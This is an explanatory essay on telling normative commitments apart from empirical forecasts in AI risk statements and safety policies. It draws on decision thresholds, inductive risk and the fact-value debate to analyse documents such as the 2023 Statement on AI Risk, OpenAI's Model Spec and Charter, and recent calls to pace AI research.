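# Separating normative commitments from empirical forecasts in AI safety and ethics statements

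## What separates a normative commitment from an empirical forecast?

A normative commitment is a statement of what someone ought to do, will do or will refuse to do. An empirical forecast is a claim about what will happen. Open letters and government papers on AI risk, and the safety policies of AI companies, contain both, often in the same sentence. The difference matters to anyone who checks a few years later how such a document has held up, because events can refute its forecasts but not its commitments.

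The best-known short example is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released in May 2023. In its single sentence, the signatories declare that reducing the danger of AI causing human extinction "should be a global priority", alongside other threats to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

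The main verb is "should be", so the sentence is normative. But it only makes sense if AI could cause human extinction, the probability is large enough to matter, and people can lower it. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also suggests a ranking, which could be by likelihood, severity, or how much attention each problem deserves. The signatories gave no probability or date, so someone who puts the risk at 1% this century and someone who puts it at 50% within ten years could both sign. They also did not describe how extinction would happen, who should act, what those people should do, or what they should give up to do it.

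In a short preamble, the Center said it wanted to "open up discussion" and let experts see how many of their colleagues shared the worry. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that the statement was kept short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to the magazine HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the Statement, with a headline that put the "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". That is a factual claim about the size of a risk, and the signatories had not made it. Two problems can deserve equal priority without being equally likely, for example if the less likely one is more neglected. Critics can also accept the facts behind the Statement and still reject its normative claim. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023)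 granted that recent advances had perhaps raised the chance of a rogue AI wiping out humanity, but argued that the words "global priority" should be kept for the most important and urgent problems, and questioned whether this was one of them.

### Promises, forecasts and their near relations

"No company should release a model that can walk a novice through building a biological weapon" and "we will not release such a model" are both normative commitments. No event can make either of them false. If the company releases the model anyway, it has broken its word. A sentence with "will" can be either a promise or a prediction. If a company's spokesperson says "we will publish our test results" and the results never appear, the company has broken a promise, whereas an outside analyst who said "they will publish their test results" has made a wrong prediction.

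"An AI system will run a research project without human help by the end of 2028" is a forecast. If 2029 arrives and no system has done it, the forecast was wrong. Probabilistic forecasts are harder to check, because neither outcome proves a person wrong for giving an event a 10% chance. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) warns that nobody can evaluate a single probability forecast, since even perfect ones will produce "false" alarms. An observer can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, but that takes many forecasts. Forecasts of extinction have the further problem that nobody would be alive to confirm a correct one.

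A projection is a claim about what would happen if stated assumptions held, without any claim that they will hold. "If spending on computing power keeps doubling every year, training runs in 2030 will cost X dollars" is a projection. The glossary in the IPCC's *AR6 WGI Annex VII*, part of the sixth assessment by the UN's climate panel, distinguishes projections from predictions because projections depend on assumptions, about the economy or technology for example, "that may or may not be realised". Events test a projection only if its assumptions come true, and they show it to be wrong if the projected result then doesn't occur.

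More often, people misread a projection by dropping the "if" and treating it as a forecast. Even specialists confuse the two. *“Prediction” or “Projection”?*, Bray and von Storch's paper on a survey of climate scientists, reports that about 29% of respondents associated projections with probable developments, contrary to the official guidelines, and about 20% associated predictions with merely possible ones. If specialists make these mistakes, newspaper readers are unlikely to keep the distinction.

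An if-then commitment is a promise to take a named action if a named, observable condition, called a tripwire, is met. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, Holden Karnofsky gave the general form: a developer promises to have safeguards Y ready for any model with a dangerous capability X, and to delay if it needs more time to build them. In the primer's example, if a model can talk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, customers must have no easy way to get that help from it. Several AI companies have built safety policies on this pattern.

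Karnofsky promoted such commitments on the grounds that people can adopt them without agreeing on whether the danger is imminent. Those who expect the capability soon will expect costly safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away will expect to pay for little more than some testing. An if-then commitment still contains beliefs about the world, namely that X would be dangerous without Y, that Y would contain the danger, and that tests can detect X before it does harm. A developer can break the commitment by reaching X and continuing without Y, but it can also technically comply by using a poor test that never detects X.

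In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced internal targets of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He said, "We may totally fail at this goal," as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Much of the press reported these targets as a forecast. The headline of Bellan (2025), *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, uses "will have". A writer at The Information called the same goal a "very specific prediction". TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025) quoted Altman's words "our goal" but then discussed what would follow if his "claim" proved correct.

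A company that sets a target date presumably thinks it has some chance of meeting it, so the target gives outsiders a little evidence about what insiders expect. But the company can miss the target without having believed anything false, and it has a good deal of control over whether the target counts as met. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had reached the intern goal. It defined "research intern" as a system able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The same post reports that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. This does not count against the claim under a definition that allows for human direction, but it might under a stricter one. A forecaster would have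 had to settle what counted as success beforehand by fixing resolution criteria, the rules by which others will judge the forecast right or wrong.

### Why facts alone do not yield an "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals begin with statements about what "is" and then switch to what "ought" to be without acknowledging the change. It seemed "altogether inconceivable" to him that an "ought" statement could be deduced from "is" statements.

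Scholars disagree about what Hume meant. The dominant twentieth-century reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* recounts, is that no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises. R. M. Hare, a British moral philosopher who endorsed this principle, called it "Hume's Law". Other interpreters think Hume was making a narrower claim, that people cannot initially discover virtue and vice by reasoning alone and also need feelings of approval and disapproval. On that view, someone who already has moral concepts may draw moral conclusions from facts, as Hume often did.

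The logical version is enough for reading policy documents. A forecast that advanced AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone this century doesn't by itself imply anything about whether we should slow AI down. That conclusion also requires a premise about how much is worth sacrificing to avoid a 5% chance of everyone's death. Writers tend to leave this premise out because nearly everybody accepts some version of it, though not all accept the same one.

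In slides from late 2025, the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how large a risk people should accept if AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone (Jones, 2025). The answer depends on risk aversion, which in this model means how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With the mildest assumption about risk aversion, people should accept a 33% chance of extinction. With the same facts but a somewhat stronger and quite conventional assumption, the cutoff falls to 2% or less, because extra consumption is worth little compared with more years of life. If AI would also halve death rates, even the most cautious people in the model would accept a 25% risk. A forecast of the danger is therefore not enough to determine the acceptable risk, which also depends on people's values and on the benefits AI would bring.

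### How the parts combine in a decision

Meteorologists have long used a simple method to combine forecasts and values. Let p be the probability of some harm, L the loss if it happens, and C the certain cost of a measure that removes the risk. Without the measure, the expected loss is p × L, so the measure is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L, the decision threshold. The forecast supplies p. C and L are also partly matters of fact, but they reflect how much people mind the cost and the harm as well.

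Roulston and Smith apply this to Aesop's shepherd boy. Sending six villagers up the hill for an hour, at $10 an hour each, costs $60. A wolf that takes three sheep at $200 apiece costs $600. The threshold is 60/600, so the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 10%, even though up to nine in ten alarms might then be false.

In an AI case, suppose the cost of a safety measure, C, is 1 and the loss, L, is 200, so the threshold is 1/200, or 0.5%. These units have some basis in Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, which values the remaining life of an average American at about 180 times a year's consumption. It divides the $10 million that US agencies commonly use as the value of a life by yearly consumption of $56,000 per person. If L is 200 years of consumption, then C is a full year of consumption, which is a high cost for a safety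 measure.

In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while concerned participants put it at 20%.

| Forecast (p) | p × L when L = 200 | Worth a cost of 1? | p × L when L = 1,000 | Worth a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.24 | No | 1.2 | Yes |
| 1% | 2 | Yes | 10 | Yes |
| 25% | 50 | Yes | 250 | Yes |

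When L is 200, the threshold is 0.5%, so the people at 1% and 25% should both support the measure. The people at 0.12% should not, even though their forecast is much closer to 1% than 25% is. If L rises to 1,000, perhaps because the loss now includes future generations, the threshold drops to 0.1%. All three forecasts then support the measure, so the disagreement about p does not affect this decision.

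If the proposal costs 20 instead of 1, with L still at 200, the threshold rises to 10%, so someone who forecasts 1% would reject the proposal and someone who forecasts 25% would support it. Whether a disagreement about AI risk matters therefore depends on whether the threshold for a given proposal falls between the two forecasts. This also explains how people with very different forecasts could sign the 2023 Statement. It named no measure and hence no cost, and all their forecasts would have exceeded the threshold for a measure with a low enough cost.

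The formula rests on several simplifying assumptions. The measure in the example removes the whole risk, which real measures rarely do. If it removes only half, the threshold at L = 200 doubles to 1%, and the person with the 1% forecast breaks even. If it removes a tenth, the threshold is 5%. Jones's model allows for partial effectiveness, and in most of the cases it covers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with ineffective spending. The formula also treats the choice as a single yes-or-no decision made now, though a government might act by degrees or wait for better information. It assumes that the people who bear C are the ones who would suffer L. Finally, it weighs outcomes by their average, which suits repeated decisions, such as whether to protect crops against frost each spring, better than decisions about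 extinction, which can happen only once.

The cost-loss rule also assumes that people heed warnings. Roulston and Smith studied what happens when false alarms make people less likely to do so. Under their simplest assumption about this effect, and when a precaution costs little relative to the loss it prevents, the best probability threshold for issuing a warning rises from close to zero to about 58%. They admit that little is known about how real audiences respond, so the figure deserves little weight. But a forecaster who worries about being ignored next time has a reason to keep quiet about small probabilities of very large harms, which are the probabilities at issue in AI. Roulston and Smith recommend publishing the probability and leaving the decision to others. A warning without a number relies on someone's unstated guess about the cost of the precaution and the size of the loss.

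The people who draft a public document about AI must therefore decide which parts of their position it should bind them to. They can endorse only the "ought", as the signatories did in 2023, and leave readers to guess the rest. They can publish their estimate of p and accept that later events may count against it. They can state the threshold, which would show how much they are prepared to sacrifice and for what. Or they can promise a specific response if a specific tripwire is crossed, without predicting when that will happen.

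## Can facts and values be fully separated in a risk statement?

In the cost-loss rule, a forecaster supplies p, the probability of harm, and other people decide how much the harm matters. This assumes that the forecaster can estimate p without judging the stakes. Philosophers of science have argued about that assumption since the late 1940s. Those who reject it rely mostly on the idea of inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one, and argue that how serious each error is depends on values.

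### The argument from inductive risk

The philosopher Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments while doing science, and not only when they choose a topic or decide how to use the results. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, which is an ethical question.

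We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient, but we would accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves the question.

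Statisticians face the same choice when they pick a significance level. At the usual 5% level, one in twenty tests with no real effect will produce a "significant" result by chance. A stricter level means fewer false alarms but more misses, and only a better experiment can reduce both.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument from the final verdict to the work that comes before it. Her main example is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then looked for liver tumours. Pathologists examined the same slides from the female rats at least three times, in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed on how to classify the growths, so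 they voted, and four votes counted as a "consensus".

A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin, while calling them all cancerous may burden industry with unnecessary rules. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help, but they could tell which rats had received the higher doses because the livers were visibly damaged.

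The study also did not establish whether dioxin has a dose below which it causes no cancer. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant excess of tumours, but with only 50 animals per group the study could not have detected a 1% increase. Countries that assumed a safe threshold set their limits about 100 times higher than countries such as the US, which assumed none.

In Douglas's view, values can affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but wanting something to be true is no reason to believe it. Values need not play any role where the chance of error is negligible or where errors would have no effect outside the field.

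Some philosophers think even this concedes too much. Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, argues that anyone who lets moral and political values into the justification of hypotheses must also accept some of the bad practices that contribute to science's replication crisis, such as bias towards funders. The dioxin case partly supports this worry. A paper company and a public health agency would weigh the two errors differently, so a pathologist working for either could defend a reading that suited their employer as a judgment about inductive risk. That is a good reason to make the weighting public. But the pathologists still needed some weighting, because any rule for borderline slides, even a coin toss, strikes a balance between the two errors.

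### An AI evaluator's finding

Suppose an evaluator has to report whether an AI model has a dangerous capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and can only answer "present" or "absent". Let p be the probability, given the test results, that the model has the capability. Let the loss from a false alarm be 1 and the loss from a miss be k. Reporting "absent" then has an expected loss of k × p, and reporting "present" has an expected loss of 1 − p. "Present" has the lower expected loss when k × p is greater than 1 − p, or equivalently when p is greater than 1/(1 + k).

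If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the evaluator should report "present" whenever p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. (The earlier C/L rule would give 1/20 rather than 1/21, because there the precaution costs the same whether or not the harm was coming. Here a report of "present" costs something only if it is wrong.)

Two evaluators who agree that the probability is 15% can therefore publish opposite findings from the same data without either being wrong about the model. A reader who sees only the word "absent" cannot tell whether the evaluator thinks the probability is 2% or 45%.

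Values would also have affected the 15%. The evaluator had to decide how many attempts to give the model. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries has a 60% chance of failing all 50 attempts, which is the same problem as with the 50 rats. The evaluator also had to grade borderline transcripts, such as one where the model got every step right except the last, and judge whether success on a harmless stand-in task means the model could help with the real one. More attempts cost money and lenient grading produces more false alarms, so each choice reflects a view of how much a miss matters.

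### Reporting probabilities instead

An obvious remedy is to drop the verdict and publish the 15%. Jeffrey (1956) proposed this in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, in answer to Rudner. He agreed that accepting hypotheses would require value judgments, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept or reject them at all.

A doctor may want to inject a child with polio vaccine, and a vet may want to inject a pet monkey from the same batch. The probability that the batch contains no active virus could be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child, so a single verdict on whether the batch is safe won't suit both. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would lead the vet to reject a batch that is acceptable for the monkey. If a scientist gives both of them the probability, each can decide. AI evaluations have the same problem, since a company deciding whether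 to release a model and a government deciding whether to warn hospitals face different consequences if they are wrong.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who announces a probability of 15% must accept the hypothesis that it is 15%, and that accepting hypotheses requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious against his own view. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like science as we know it. Books on electrodynamics, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached.

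Rudner is right that value judgments affect the estimate, but they usually matter much less once the evaluator publishes a number. Suppose strict grading of the borderline transcripts would have given 8%, and lenient grading 25%. The choice of grading changes the decision only for readers who think a miss is between 3 and 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Readers who think it is 20 times as bad will treat the capability as present under either grading, and those who weigh the errors equally will treat it as absent. If the evaluator had reported only "absent", the evaluator's own ratio would have decided the matter for every reader.

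This works less well as the range gets wider. *Making Uncertainties Explicit*, a chapter on Jeffrey's proposal, concludes that scientists can achieve his ideal where their choice of methods adds little further uncertainty and where nobody is likely to manipulate or misunderstand the probabilities they report. Estimates of extinction risk from AI probably fail the first condition because they depend heavily on who is asked, as the gap between sceptics and concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study shows. It is doubtful that they meet the second, if only because people tend to hear a recommendation in words like "unlikely".

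Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012) defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise on policy, partly because of how they must report their results. For example, an evaluator whose template offers only "low", "medium" and "high" must decide which way to round a borderline estimate, and each choice risks a different error.

### Hedging until the doubt disappears

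In 2013, the philosopher Gregor Betz suggested another way to keep value judgments out of scientific claims. Instead of attaching a probability to a doubtful claim, scientists can weaken it until it is beyond reasonable doubt. Ward and Creel (2024) explain in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* that scientists can do this by giving a range, saying only that something is possible, or stating a debatable assumption as a condition. For example, "Covid vaccines reduce the risk of asymptomatic infection" might become "if asymptomatic and symptomatic infections respond similarly to the vaccines, the vaccines reduce the risk of asymptomatic infection". Betz wanted scientists to give policymakers only statements that are roughly as certain as "coal burns". There would then be no inductive risk worth weighing, and democratic decision-makers would settle the questions of value.

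Ward and Creel object that very few useful claims are that certain. Climate scientists could safely say that the average surface temperature will change by between −5°C and 15°C over the next century, but no government could plan with a range that wide. Ward and Creel also cite other critics of Betz, who point out that someone must decide which doubts are reasonable, and that scientists can be unsure even about what is possible.

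In AI evaluation, a statement like "the model failed in all 50 attempts with these prompts and tools" is close to Betz's standard. It is worth publishing because people can rely on it even if they disagree about how bad it would be to miss a dangerous capability. But a regulator wants to know whether the model could help a determined group with more time and better tools, and answering that requires an uncertain inference from the tests. Betz's method therefore works for recording what evaluators did and saw, but not for most of the conclusions a decision depends on.

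Ward and Creel still favour hedging in many cases because governments use scientific claims to justify coercive policies. A hedged claim is more likely to rest on standards that the people subject to those policies share.

### Words that describe and judge at once

Risk statements also contain words like "safe" and "catastrophic", which both describe and judge. Philosophers call these thick concepts. Hilary Putnam's example in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) is "cruel". A historian who calls a king cruel describes how the king behaved and also condemns it. R. M. Hare, who defended "Hume's Law", thought we could split such words into a neutral description and a separate judgment. Putnam replied that we can't work out which acts count as cruel without drawing on the moral outlook that the word expresses. He accepted that distinguishing facts from values is useful for some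 purposes, but he thought the two were entangled and denied that every statement is wholly one or the other.

Policy writers can separate facts from values more than the example of cruelty suggests, because they can define their terms. A safety policy could define an event as "catastrophic" if it kills more than 1,000 people. Whether an event killed that many is a question of fact. The choice of 1,000 and the decision to count deaths but not, say, the fall of a democracy are still value judgments, but readers can see them and object to them.

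US regulators assumed that no dose of a DNA-damaging chemical is entirely safe, so they set an "acceptable" risk, which Douglas gives as a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of cancer. People who live near a chemical plant can reject that standard without disputing the toxicology.

The claim "This model is safe to release" combines an estimate of the risk with a judgment that the risk is acceptable, and perhaps with an unstated comparison to the benefits or to rival models. Two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the claim is true. Defining "safe" helps, but many readers will skip the definition and take the word in its ordinary sense.

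### The American attempt at a division of labour

After disputes over the regulation of saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, the US Congress asked for a study of how federal agencies assess risks. The resulting report, known as the Red Book, was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). It defined risk assessment as using the available facts to work out how a hazard affects people's health, and risk management as choosing what to do about the hazard while considering economic, social and political concerns.

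The committee did not think this made assessment purely factual. Assessors often lack conclusive evidence and have to choose between possible inferences, for instance when they select a mathematical model to estimate the effects of low doses from those of high doses. The committee acknowledged that such choices can involve policy as well as science, and called them "risk assessment policy". It wanted agencies to keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessment and management, but opposed moving assessment to a separate organisation, because assessors and managers need to talk to each other and a reorganisation wouldn't produce better data. It instead recommended uniform guidelines that would fix the choice of inferences in advance, written assessments that explain those choices, and independent scientific review.

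Later reports revised this framework. The National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) extended it from human health to ecological risks. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) changed it more, finding that every step involves judgments, including formulating the problem and selecting which outcomes to consider. It said that even the final description of a risk involves "complex, value-laden judgments". It therefore called for discussion between technical experts and the affected citizens, who may know things the experts don't. *Science and Decisions* (2009) kept the conceptual distinction between assessment and management but asked agencies to start with the options for dealing with a hazard, so that assessors would know which questions mattered to the decision. The Council thus kept the distinction but relied on it less to keep values out of the assessment.

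### Showing where the values enter

Stamenkovic (2023) argues in *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'* that scientists should minimise the influence of outside values when they accept or reject claims, rather than try to exclude it. An AI evaluator could do much of this by separately publishing the raw results, the rule for grading borderline transcripts, the probability, and how far the probability moves under a different rule. If the evaluator also gives a verdict, it could state how much worse it considers a miss than a false alarm. A reader who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad could then replace the 4.8% threshold with about 1% and reach a different finding from the same data. Some medical guideline panels already do something similar when they rate the evidence separately from the advice.

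Rudner similarly thought of objectivity as being precise about which value judgments an inquiry contains. Evaluators won't manage this completely. Ward and Creel cite the philosopher Rune Nyrup's argument that values affect so many scientific choices that scientists don't notice them all. As a partial remedy, people with different priorities could grade the same transcripts independently, much as three sets of pathologists read the same rat livers, and the evaluator could publish how far their counts differ.

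## What do AI policy statements commit to at present?

Ten documents from 2017 to 2026 show how governments, AI companies and campaigners combine commitments with forecasts. Most of their clauses state a value, a forecast, a condition, or an action that somebody will or should take. A few only describe the present, so readers can check them now. Ten documents are too few to show how common any pattern is, but they include some of the most prominent statements on AI, and they differ a lot in how much of their content depends on a prediction being correct.

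### Principles that predict little

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. Under these principles, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle and should not pose "unreasonable" safety risks. If a system risks causing "undue harm", people should be able to override, repair or decommission it.

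The principles consist almost entirely of value judgments, which no event can refute and which apply to a spam filter as much as to a system that outperforms its makers. But they use the words "unreasonable" and "undue" in place of a decision threshold. Two governments can therefore endorse the same principles and regulate the same product differently, if one accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident and the other accepts only one in a million.

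On 30 November 2026, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree on the broad principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" for an international agreement: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

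"Control" could mean that a person approves each step an AI system takes, that a person can stop it, or only that a person chose its goal. A company whose AI agents run experiments while its staff sleep would break the rule on the strictest reading but not the loosest. It is also unclear which humans Burnham meant. He said elected governments should shape AI's future, but control by a company's employees would also be human control.

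Burnham's announcement also contains forecasts, and they are stronger than the advice behind them. He read a parliamentary committee part of a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published by the MP Liam Byrne (2026), the Institute wrote that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development. The Institute called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement. In the official summary of Burnham's remarks, it "looks like we could be approaching" that moment, and in his own quoted statement, "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

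The principle doesn't depend on the bolder forecast. Someone who thinks self-building AI is decades away could still want humans to stay in control, and incident reports would be useful for today's systems. The forecast mainly supports the word "urgently". If no tipping point comes, Burnham or his successors would have to defend the campaign's timing, but not its aim.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, is also mostly normative but far more precise. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) explains that the Spec is "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly". It usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what the models do. OpenAI considers "Be honest" a good value but an incomplete decision procedure, since honesty can conflict with warmth. Under the Spec, the model should resolve that conflict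 by being polite without telling white lies that could amount to flattery and harm the user's interests. The Spec also ranks instructions, so a user can ask for a mocking "roast" but can't get help making a bomb.

OpenAI released a set of test scenarios with that post to measure how far its models comply. Developers can therefore test whether a model meets a behavioural target even though the target predicts nothing. A failed test is evidence of a fault in the model or its training, and the target does not change.

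In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. "Care" includes following relevant social and professional norms (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026), but this leaves much open. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that few people would disagree with the five values and that they often conflict (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). He mainly objected that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in hard cases.

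This criticism applies to only part of the document. Mowshowitz also quotes a new rule that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. An engineer could already test whether a model follows this rule. But whoever makes a normative commitment can always revise it, and OpenAI moved the section on controlling side effects from the level that nobody outside the company can override to one that users can override.

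Even OpenAI's Model Spec relies on forecasts in places. In March, OpenAI wrote that it expects AI to become "a foundational technology for society", and gave this as a reason for imposing few rules that limit intellectual freedom. It also doesn't want to decide moral questions for everyone, so it would probably keep the policy even if the forecast proved wrong. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* justifies the October changes on the grounds that OpenAI's models are getting smarter and taking more consequential actions, and so need good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. That argument would be weaker if progress stalled.

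### Commitments that depend on a condition

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 principles for AI. One is that, as there is no consensus, people should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". This is a rule about how to forecast, not a prediction that AI will reach any particular level. If researchers agreed on a limit, the stated reason for the rule would no longer apply.

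The rule guards only against underestimating future AI. A government that planned on AI never writing good software would have violated it, but one that planned on human-level AI by 2020 would not have. The lack of consensus would have equally justified a rule against strong assumptions in both directions.

The Future of Life Institute organised the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They want the prohibition to stay until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably.

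In the if-then commitments that Karnofsky described, a developer continues until a test reveals a dangerous capability. Under the prohibition on superintelligence, developers would have to stop until others were satisfied, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to build the technology. The signatories did not have to agree on when superintelligence might arrive. If superintelligence turned out to be impossible, the prohibition would do little harm unless regulators interpreted it so broadly that it also blocked useful, weaker systems.

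The conditions are the weak point. Scientists would have to agree that development "will" be safe, which is itself a forecast, and the signatories did not say how many scientists make a consensus, whether public buy-in means 51% or 80% support, or in which countries it is needed. Without resolution criteria, one side could declare the conditions met after one favourable poll, and the other could deny it indefinitely.

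OpenAI's 2018 Charter includes a promise with a condition that is even harder to check. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but suggests that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

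The trigger for this commitment is a forecast. Evaluators can test whether a model will guide a novice through making a pathogen, but they can't test whether a rival's chance of building AGI within two years is 45% or 55%. OpenAI would have to estimate that chance itself without fully seeing the rival's research, and a high estimate would oblige it to stop competing. If it did nothing, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had broken its promise or had honestly estimated the chance at 45%.

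In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by early 2027, less than two years away. Someone could have argued that OpenAI's Charter therefore obliged it to start helping Anthropic, if they believed the forecast, thought Anthropic would get there first, took "powerful AI" to be roughly the same as AGI, and accepted Anthropic's description of itself as a safety-focused company. OpenAI could have rejected any one of those premises, and the two companies went on competing.

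### Proposals that rest on forecasts

Anthropic told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting advice for a national AI plan, that it expected powerful AI to emerge in "late 2026 or early 2027". It defined powerful AI partly as AI with the intellectual abilities of a Nobel Prize winner or better in most disciplines. It recommended that the government test models for national security risks, tighten export controls on chips and improve security at AI companies. It also wanted the country to build 50 gigawatts of additional power for the AI industry by 2027.

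These recommendations depend on the date to very different degrees. Testing would be worthwhile even if powerful AI were ten years away, because weaker models can also help attackers. Export controls might be more useful on a longer timeline, since they take time to have an effect, or less useful, since China would have longer to develop its own chips. The power target depends on the date most. Fifty gigawatts is roughly the output of fifty large nuclear reactors, and a government that rejected Anthropic's forecast would have had much less reason to build that much capacity in two years.

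The 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July were more careful. They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", which can be true even if the companies are mistaken. They said it was hard to predict how much automation would speed up progress, but saw "a real risk" that capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

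Some signatories made bolder claims in personal comments below the letter. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote that the companies are "very close" to AI that outperforms the most capable humans by nearly any measure of intelligence. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race if it is to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that "if it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity", people should be intentional about how they introduce it. They could all sign the letter because it commits them only to the claim that a real risk exists.

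If AI research turns out to be hard to automate, the tools will go unused and the world will have wasted some effort. By the cost-loss rule, a precaution with small downsides is worth taking even when the probability of harm is low, so the request would still be justified if the forecast greatly overestimated how easy automation is. Underestimating the speed of progress is a bigger problem. Countries might need years to develop ways of verifying each other's compliance, and if progress speeds up within months, the tools will come too late. A critic could also deny that the downsides are small, because a government that can control the pace of AI research might misuse that power.

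Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the letter and went further in September, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. In the same essay, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. That claim gives a time frame, but the word "could" makes it almost impossible to refute. It also counts against his proposal to some extent, because if he is right, slowing down may delay the cures, which raises C in the cost-loss rule.

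Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing the frontier more generally. The first three would be useful at almost any rate of progress. He still opposed a pause because he believed that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He added, about safety, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

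That is a dramatic if-then commitment, but only a change of mind among Anthropic's leaders would trigger it, and Amodei named no evidence that would change their minds. He wrote that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small", but gave no number. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this optimism instead of arguing for it. The complaint is fair about the opening of Amodei's essay, and it matters because the case against a pause depends on that optimism.

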